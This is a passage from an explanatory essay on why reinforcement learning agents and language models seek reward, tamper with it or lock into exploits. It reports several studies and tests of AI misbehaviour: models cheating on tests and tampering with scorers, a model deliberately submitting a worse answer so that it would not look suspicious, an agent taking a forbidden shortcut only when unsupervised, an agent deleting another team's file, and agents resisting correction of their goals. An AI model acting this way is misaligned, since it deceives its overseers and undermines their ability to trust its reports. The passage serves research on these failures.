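Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum at about 45 and say all four models nearly solved the environment. However, some of these models exploited flawed rewards in other grids.

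The high scores do not show that the models avoided harming themselves. GPT-5-mini's average is almost 3 points above the estimated maximum. The most likely explanation is that it often drank the whisky, collected the 5 points and still walked straight to the gold, which would be possible if drinking had little or no effect on its moves. In the original test, the whisky raised an exploration rate built into the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues thought the test made no sense for A2C, another algorithm they studied, because A2C doesn't explore that way. A language model has no such rate either, and Çağatan and Zhao do not explain how they made its moves random.

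The models also could not have known the danger in advance, because their instructions listed the moves and showed the grid but did not mention what the whisky does. A model that walked past the flask may simply have taken the shortest route to the gold. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the other grids but not on this one, so whether a language model would learn from experience to avoid the whisky remains untested.

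### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) studied a more gradual kind of self-harm in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In the video game *Snake*, the player steers a snake towards seeds. Each seed makes the snake one unit longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives k times the reward of a seed but makes the snake grow by u units, which makes the rest of the game harder.

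They call a policy addictive if it takes the drug for the immediate reward even though this lowers the total score in the long run. They derive two conditions for an n × n grid and a snake of starting length L₀:

- (k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀, so the drug's extra reward outweighs anything the snake could still earn from seeds.
- k / u < 1, so the drug pays less than seeds for each unit of growth.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 20 per seed. With k = 6 and u = 8, a drug gives a reward of 120 but takes up eight squares, so it yields 15 per square. A snake that filled the 60 free squares by eating only seeds would get 1,200, compared with about 900 from eating only drugs.

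Behzadan and colleagues compared this setting with a weaker drug (k = 1.5, u = 4) and with a harmless item that gave no reward and no growth. They trained a Q-learning agent 20 times in each setting. The agents with the harmless item scored highest and were still improving when the others had levelled off. Agents in both drug settings ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

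The experiments do not test the first condition, although Behzadan and colleagues state that the stronger drug meets it. With k = 6, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. k would have to exceed 55 to meet the condition. The second condition would then require u to exceed 55 as well, so a single drug would nearly fill the board. The first condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so addictive behaviour below the threshold does not contradict it.

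The comparison with addiction is also loose. Behzadan and colleagues start from a 2004 model by the neuroscientist A. David Redish, in which a brain learns from the gap between the reward it predicts and the reward it gets. A drug such as cocaine adds a surge that no prediction can cancel, so the brain's estimate of the drug's value keeps rising. The drug in *Snake* gives an ordinary reward that Q-learning can learn to predict.

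Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents settled into a mediocre policy and that more exploration could get them out of it, though training would take longer. That would make this a case of lock-in. But discounting may also have played a part. Behzadan and colleagues evaluate the agents by total score, while the agents discount future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a seed 22 steps away counts for only a tenth of its reward. An agent that knew the game perfectly might therefore still take the drug, and more exploration would not change that.

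## Do trained agents actually seek reward?

The delusion box, the hedonistic chess agent and Cohen and colleagues' argument about a message and its referent all concern agents that choose actions because they expect reward. Training may not produce such agents. A robot can earn high reward by habitually picking up rubbish, without ever considering the reward, and such a robot might have no interest in door C.

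### What reward does to a learner

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning probably does not usually create reward optimisers. Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so the robot becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes and that it could press the button itself. But it has never acted on a thought about pressing the button, so reward has never strengthened such thoughts. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds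 like something an agent must enjoy.

The formula for the policy gradient shows the same thing. After an agent takes action a and receives reward r, the method changes the policy's settings in proportion to

r ∇log π(a).

The reward sets only the size and direction of the change. An action the agent never takes doesn't appear in the formula, so no reward directly makes it more likely. It can still become more likely indirectly, because updating a neural network in one situation also affects what it does in others.

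Turner argues that training, which keeps whatever earns high reward, favours agents that aim for things that coincide with reward as strongly as agents that aim for reward itself. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that pursue the goal or red objects as much as agents that pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

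Experiments on simpler agents support the idea that an agent can end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over. The experiments don't show whether reward itself might be a salient feature for an agent that knows about its own training.

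Turner does not rule out agents that optimise for reward. Someone who eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that thought and come to care more about reward. An agent might also press the button by accident early in training, much as Olds's rats found the electric current, and then press it more and more. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

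### Refusing the experience

Some theorems do guarantee that a learner finds the policy with the highest reward. Q-learning, for example, finds it in a finite problem if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and gradually makes its corrections smaller. Once the agent has tried door C often enough, the high value behind the door spreads back to the states that lead there, and the agent learns to walk towards it from anywhere. Turner points out that if such guarantees applied to people, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel to take it.

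The guarantees don't apply to people, because people don't try every action. A robot in the real world won't either, since doing so would soon destroy it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, adds that an agent may leave gaps in its exploration on purpose. Suppose the robot has come to want rubbish put away and now understands how its training works. It can foresee that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button instead, leaving the rubbish on the floor. So it avoids the button, just as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to end up caring only about the drug.

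Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way when it refuses to replace its goal. An agent that reasons this way may also resist correction, so Byrnes does not offer the argument as a reason to feel safe.

Whether such an agent should avoid a reward depends on how training changes the agent. Suppose an agent wants raspberries but would get more reward for eating blueberries. If reward strengthens the particular desire behind each action, the agent should avoid blueberries, because eating them would teach it to want them. But if training compares whole policies and keeps the ones that get the most reward, an agent that passes up blueberries may be replaced by one that eats them. It should then eat blueberries to keep wanting raspberries. Such an agent would pursue reward throughout training without valuing it for its own sake.

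Gaps in exploration also protect the intended goal only if the reward matches the task in the situations the agent does meet. Rewards from human raters rarely do. A chatbot that works out what a rater will like can often score slightly higher than one that only tries to help. Training on ordinary conversations therefore regularly rewards thinking about the rater, even if the chatbot never finds a way to tamper with its reward. The chatbot may still not learn to do this, because learning algorithms can favour simpler or better established habits over ones that score slightly higher.

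### Agents that could learn to want reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which change a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. Aslanides's maze agent does plan, and it headed for the tile that fixed its reward even though it had never visited that tile. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward can choose to press the button without having pressed it before, as long as its model correctly predicts what pressing will do.

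Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that AIXI resembles anything people will train. A planner that learned its model from experience might also wrongly predict that pressing the button brings no reward, if it had only seen reward follow tidying.

That mistake becomes less likely as learners get better at generalising. A language model is trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In its first few episodes, it can therefore already reason about what a grader will check, and if that reasoning helps, the reward will strengthen it. Turner's robot had no such reasoning for reward to strengthen. Turner mentioned in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations, but had not yet analysed how.

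Developers also select among training methods, keeping those whose models score best. If agents that want reward score higher, developers may unintentionally choose the methods that produce them. The comparison with evolution is also weaker here, because a language model already has a concept of a grader, while animals had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a motive.

None of this shows that agents seek reward rather than one of several related goals that training would also favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal and leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning, but the related goals share these advantages. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward function evaluates only the motives a model explores, so the goal the model learns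 may depend on what it happens to try.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and one that cares about the grader will act alike, so good behaviour in training can't show which kind a model is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with that belief.

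Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve the claim or realise it is being tested. In one trial, a model sided with users and explained that this was what graders would reward. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents left out examples of AI models acting on those preferences, because a model might just copy them.

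The documents also had to describe what someone other than the grader wanted, because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it. The researchers saw a similar inference in early experiments, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

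So the researchers make two copies of each model and give them opposite stories. One copy learns that the grader likes a feature f and the developer dislikes it, and the other learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that contain f, the effect is

R(grader likes f, developer dislikes f) − R(grader dislikes f, developer likes f).

A positive result means the model's behavior agrees with the grader. Before most comparisons, the researchers convert the shares to log-odds so that a very common or very rare feature can still show a large effect.

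They checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these targets each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checkpoints came from a run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers used matters of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little. Training seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in particular,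 not to instructions in general.

In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership valued completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
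|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The 9 per cent figure is striking because the model became honest when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, even though the same documents said that its developer would prefer it to finish the task.

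Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward merely builds habits. A model with a fixed habit of completing tasks would not drop it on learning that the grader now prefers something else. But Turner's main claim is that agents won't value reward for its own sake, and the test can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Siding with a grader is also a weaker behavior than seizing control of the reward. The o3 checkpoints come from one run without safety training, and the tests mostly concern coding, where the researchers expected the effect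 to be strongest.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a training course, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The training did not make Olmo more likely to side with the grader. Olmo may have had less of this training than o3, or learned less about its grader.

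### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If some training runs produce reward-seekers and others don't, we need to find out why. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against several reinforcement learning pipelines.

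The earlier essay *Physics of RL* offers one hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. A language model can approach each task by reasoning about the grader or by using know-how specific to that task. Let p be the probability that it reasons about the grader, G the average reward when it does, and T the average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is pG + (1 − p)T, and in the simplest case the policy gradient changes the log-odds of grader reasoning in proportion to

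p(1 − p)(G − T).

Training makes reasoning about the grader more common if it earns more reward than task know-how. But this happens slowly while such reasoning is rare, and task know-how improves with practice in the meantime. Since both can eventually earn full reward, task know-how may come to earn as much as reasoning about the grader before that reasoning becomes common.

Variety changes how much practice each approach gets. Suppose training lasts a million episodes and the model reasons about the grader in 1 per cent of them.

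| Number of environments | Practice at reasoning about the grader | Practice at each environment's own know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 episodes | 990,000 episodes |
| 1,000 | 10,000 episodes | 990 episodes |

These figures assume that skill at predicting the grader carries over fully between environments and that task know-how doesn't carry over at all. With one environment, task know-how gets 99 times as much practice as grader prediction, but with 1,000 environments, the know-how for each one gets only about a tenth as much practice as grader prediction. In the essay's simulations, adding more environments could offset making grader reasoning rarer at the start.

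The result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. Nobody has yet confirmed these assumptions for large models. One commenter on the essay objects that motives tied to a particular task may make the best strategies for it easier to notice and learn. Another points out that reasoning about a grader takes effort, so it isn't worthwhile if the model needs the direct skill anyway. A third argues that variety should also favour honest general skills such as arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

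Turner anticipated part of this in a 2022 essay. Turner accepts that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while strengthening each task's own skills only narrowly, but adds that such training selects just as hard for agents that do the rewarded activities.

The o3 results fit the idea that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it, because they come from earlier and later stages of one run rather than from runs with different amounts of variety. A direct test would hold the amount of training fixed, change only the number of environments, and measure each model's sensitivity to its grader.

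### Does less cheating mean less reward-seeking?

Frontier models still cheat on some tests, at widely differing rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five of them on tasks that require finding hidden text on a computer system without breaking the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the models searched the web for answers, got round the limits of their test environment or probed the software that ran the test. When the Institute asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

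In December, a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan found that cheating rates varied much more widely, from very low for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models to very high for some of their rivals. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts actions such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same results, gives more figures and adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

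| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.6% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
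| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The lower rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in December don't measure progress since July, because the two tests set different tasks and count different things. Even the ranking of models can change between tests. GPT-5.6-Sol cheated less than GPT-5.4 in the Institute's test, but Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Comparing models within Gray Swan's test is more informative. Cheating rates there differ by a factor of almost 80 between models released around the same time, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable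 result of making models more capable.

A low rate of cheating is good for getting work done, but it is weaker evidence of an agent's motives. The boat in the lagoon cheated without any notion of reward, and a reward-seeker that expects a grader to catch it has good reason to work honestly. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may score very well on alignment tests because it aims to please the grader. They cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

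A model can also consider its grader without writing about it. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of one of Gray Swan's low scorers, Anthropic's researchers found that unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on thinking about the grader.

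It therefore matters how OpenAI and Anthropic reached such low rates. If they removed the flaws that let models earn reward by cheating, their models had fewer chances to learn that studying the grader is worthwhile, and the experiment with gpt-oss-120b suggests that they would seek reward less. But if the companies penalised the cheating they caught, the models may have learned only what graders notice.

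## Why do learning algorithms stay with an exploit that pays less than the task?

The boat in the lagoon stays there because leaving would lower its score. But a learning algorithm can also settle on a behaviour that earns less observed reward than the task would. The greedy learner behind door A is the simplest case of this lock-in. Its reward already favours room B, so the problem is how it learns.

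### Committing too early

A learner that chooses at random can still lock itself in. Developers who train an agent with the policy gradient usually subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the reward r, so the update after action a is proportional to

(r − b) ∇log π(a)

An action becomes more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when its reward is below it. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that corruption cancels out in decoupled approval. But it changes individual updates, and an unlucky run of updates can determine what the agent tries next.

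Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrate this with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. They set the baseline at −1 and used the natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the action taken. Since 0 is above −1, every play of the worse machine makes the learner more likely to play it again. Suppose the learner starts at even odds, uses a step size of 0.5 and happens to pick the worse machine several times in a row:

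| Plays of the worse machine so far | Chance of picking the better one next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 6% |

The chance of playing the better machine shrinks so quickly that this learner has a probability of about 24 per cent of never playing it. In the experiments by Chung and colleagues, the share of runs that ended on the worse machine rose with step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

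A better baseline can prevent this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that if the baseline is the policy's expected reward and the step size is suitable, the learner will eventually find the best action, because that action's probability never vanishes. For problems with many states, the proof assumes that training can start in any of them, which is not true of an agent that always starts at the entrance of a maze. Finding the best action can also take a very long time, since policy gradient methods can be slow to leave a mediocre policy.

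### A reward with a ceiling

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether limiting the reward from an exploit stops the exploit from displacing the task. The learner was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. The first task was DoorKey, in which an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success after t steps earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640.

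The agent also gets a homeostatic reward, which pays it for relieving needs that build up over time, as eating relieves hunger. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door lowers the matching need by 1, down to a minimum of 0. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive:

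D before the step − D after the step

In some runs, the agent also had a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step gives a reward of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The needs then grow back, and the agent loses exactly as much reward during that growth as it gains from tampering again. With g at 1/160, for example, each need rises from 0 to 0.1 in 16 steps, for a total loss of 0.03, and tampering a second time gains back 0.03.

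So the agent can never collect more than 0.75 from its needs. With a discount factor γ, the total over three steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃.

Drive is never negative, so no term after D₀ can raise the total. The same cancellation works for any number of steps, and D₀ is 0.75, so an episode in which the agent fails the task returns at most 0.75.

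Solving the task gives a higher return than the exploit. A 17-step solution, the median length of the shortest solutions in DoorKey, earns about 0.98 from the task alone before discounting. Fast-growing needs can reduce the return, so Metoyer computed full discounted returns for 200 layouts of each task. In every layout, and at every growth rate used in the experiments, at least one solution returned more than 0.75. In the settings with the tamper action, the best solutions used it once or twice, still finished the task, and returned at least 1.46.

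### What PPO learned

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting for two million steps each, and counted an agent as successful if it solved at least 90 per cent of episodes at the end of training. Normalisation here means rescaling each batch of training signals to a standard size. In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball.

| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with tamper action | Solved without it |
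|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, 2 of 80 agents learned DoorKey with the tamper action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With normalisation on and no needs, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, so agents did worse with needs they could reset than with no needs.

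The failed agents' policies stayed close to random, which Metoyer measured by entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). With seven actions, entropy is highest, at about 1.95, when all are equally likely. The median entropy in the four DoorKey settings with the tamper action was between 1.84 and 1.94. A random agent would press the tamper action on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. That was enough to collect 93 to 96 per cent of the ceiling, but their total return was less than half that of the best solutions.

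All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had begun to learn the task before losing what they had learned. The greedy learner behind door A never finds out what is behind door B, but most of these agents found the better option and learned almost nothing from it.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. Occasional random presses keep the needs low, so a nearly random policy earns close to the ceiling. Each press also brings an immediate reward, whereas a nearly random agent seldom reaches the goal. The frequent small rewards may therefore affect learning more than the rare large one.

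A standard remedy for lock-in is the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Metoyer used a coefficient of 0.01 throughout. A larger bonus seems unlikely to help agents whose policies are already almost as random as possible.

Charging the agent for each press did help, as DoorKey runs with slow-growing needs and normalisation showed:

| Cost per press | Solved | Presses per 100 steps | Median episode length |
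|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 | 22 steps |

On a simplified grid, an optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty that returned the agent to the task was well above that. This method requires the designer to be able to penalize every press, however. In the apple-collecting world of Uesato and colleagues, a penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector.

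### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. In one of those 9, Metoyer predicted that a cost of 0.1 would be too low and that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task, but all 20 solved it.

A hypothesis about how lock-in begins also failed. Even without the tamper action, an agent can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again to relieve one need. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent settled into this habit when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The habit gives a poor return, with a discounted average of about −0.94 at a growth rate of 1/20, because the other two needs rise almost to the maximum. Metoyer expected that agents locked in before they first found the goal, and that starting some episodes in the goal room early in training would cut the number to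 four or fewer out of 20. With this change, ten agents still locked in, compared with nine without it.

Contrary to the prediction, the habit also did not carry over to KeyCorridor. Agents there repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all of them stopped, and all of them solved the task. Learners can therefore drop a poor habit unaided, but the study does not establish why only some do.

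The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer also compared the returns only after the experiments, using solutions that use the whole grid, while the agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. But agents without the tamper action solved the task with the same limited view, and the other agents could have behaved the same way.

### Language models that start out competent

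Çağatan and Zhao found a related problem when they trained language models on text versions of the AI safety gridworlds. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and recorded the observed reward and the true reward, which the models never saw. They trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which ran the model four times from the same starting point and reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

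Lock-in is clearest in Island Navigation, where the observed and true rewards are the same. The agent loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching a goal, and the episode ends if it walks into the water. The three smaller models learned to head for the water. In their written reasoning, they mistook it for the goal, and the scoring reinforced the mistake. An agent scores about 45 if it reaches the goal, −4 if it drowns after four steps, and −50 if it wanders for all 50 steps. If none of the four attempts in a group reaches the goal, drowning is the best result in that group. One of the three runs with the largest model learned to reach the goal.

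Çağatan and Zhao attribute the models' failure to leave the exploit to their initial competence. An untrained neural network moves at random, so it covers much of a small grid by chance. A language model can already read the grid, so it heads straight for whatever looks like the nearest reward, and the four attempts in each group tend to be alike. If a better route turns up once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99 per cent of groups will not contain it, and GRPO can't reinforce a route that the model hasn't tried.

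They give the same explanation for two other grids, but there the rewards themselves are enough to account for the behaviour.

| Grid | What the models learned | Observed reward compared with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | To walk into the water | Much lower |
| Boat Race | To go back and forth over one tile | The same |
| Absent Supervisor | To take a forbidden shortcut | Higher when nobody is watching |

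Boat Race is the grid version of *CoastRunners*. The boat gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 per step. Leike and colleagues, who designed the grid, point out that going back and forth over one arrow earns as much as completing laps. The observed rewards were indeed close. The larger trained models got about 22 by going back and forth, and an untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about 24 by completing laps. The true reward was about 0 for going back and forth and about 48 for laps, but a trained model that discovered laps would have gained only about 2 points of observed reward by switching.

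In Absent Supervisor, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Taking the shortcut always reduces the true reward by 30 points, but it reduces the observed reward only if the supervisor is present. The agent therefore gets the highest observed reward by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent.

The largest model seems to have learned just that. It ended with an observed reward of about 40, close to the maximum, so it must usually have avoided the penalty when supervised. Its true reward was about 25. Half of the episodes were unsupervised, and taking the 30-point shortcut in all of those would produce this gap of 15. The 7-billion-parameter model had the same gap in its two successful runs, but its observed reward was only about 25, as if it took the shortcut even when supervised. On this reading, the larger model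 found the safe route but used it only when the observed reward made it worthwhile, so more exploration would not have changed its behavior.

### Trying to widen the search

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to break the models of these habits. In one prompt, they told the model to value unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it anyway. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference either.

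These two results provide little evidence about lock-in because Çağatan and Zhao report them only for Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a model that explores well should find it.

Two other remedies also failed in Island Navigation, which is a fairer test. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts did not help, because the models still rarely tried the right route. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the models' behaviour unchanged. At 0.1, their text became incoherent and their rewards swung wildly.

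An entropy bonus makes a language model choose each word, or part of a word, more randomly. This can change how the model describes a plan without changing the plan itself. The model has to follow an unusual plan for many steps to reach an unfamiliar part of the grid, and random word choices rarely lead it to do so.

### When curiosity becomes the trap

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for finding something new, which can keep it on an unfamiliar route for longer. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a common version in which the agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and the bonus is its prediction error. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing a bonus, so the agent moves on.

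A curiosity bonus can work very well. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. In this "noisy television" problem, an agent's prediction errors about a new room shrink as it learns the layout, but it can never learn to predict a random channel. If the bonus is the surprise of an observation, measured as −log₂ of its predicted probability, a television with eight equally likely channels gives the agent a bonus of 3 bits at every switch, however long it trains.

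Metoyer's tamper action resembles the television's remote control, since both let the agent produce its own reward without doing the task. But the tamper action can never give the agent a reward above 0.75, while the curiosity bonus for watching television has no such limit. If the bonus is a large enough part of the agent's total reward, watching television may be the policy that maximizes that total, in which case the bonus has turned a problem with learning into a flawed objective.

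Researchers have known since 1991 that noise can trap agents rewarded for prediction errors, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). A later remedy rewards only errors about things the agent can affect. This works for a television that changes by itself but fails if the agent can change the channel. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes separating noise from novelty in the agent's own model of the world, so that the agent gets a bonus only for novelty.

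The first remedy was to reward learning progress instead of prediction error, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) revives it. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is this estimate minus the first network's current error. For random noise, the two are about equal, so the bonus is close to zero. Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could also freeze the car and watch random readings. The figures show how much of the range of positions and speeds each method explored.

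| What the bonus rewards | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Errors about things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding progress gave the best coverage in the noisy version, but less coverage than the other two methods when there was no noise. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

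Better learning algorithms would not solve this problem if the bonus itself is at fault. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The machine also has a display, which shows digits in random colours. The digits depend on the agent's button presses, and the agent already knows the rule that produces them. At the start, the agent must permanently choose either to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or to keep the display on and skip the answer.

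Only the first choice lets the agent learn something it could not otherwise learn in any fixed time, because a silent alarm might always ring later. But an agent that perfectly maximises its surprise will keep the display on, since each random colour adds one more bit. An agent that gets a bonus for rarely seen observations will also keep it on if it runs for at least 64 steps, and so will an agent that gets a bonus for its influence over what it will see next. Viteri and colleagues show that, when the number of possible worlds is finite, an agent avoids this mistake if its bonus is the total information it gains about which world it is in, without discounting.

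## Why is it not enough to explore everything?

Exploring more is the natural way to avoid lock-in, and theorists have designed agents that explore enough to find the best behaviour in any world a computer could simulate. That much exploration is dangerous in a world with traps. Unless the world offers unusually high rewards, such an agent will eventually do everything it remains able to do, including whatever destroys it. An agent that explores less may survive, but it can get stuck with a poor policy for its whole life.

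### Too frightened to leave

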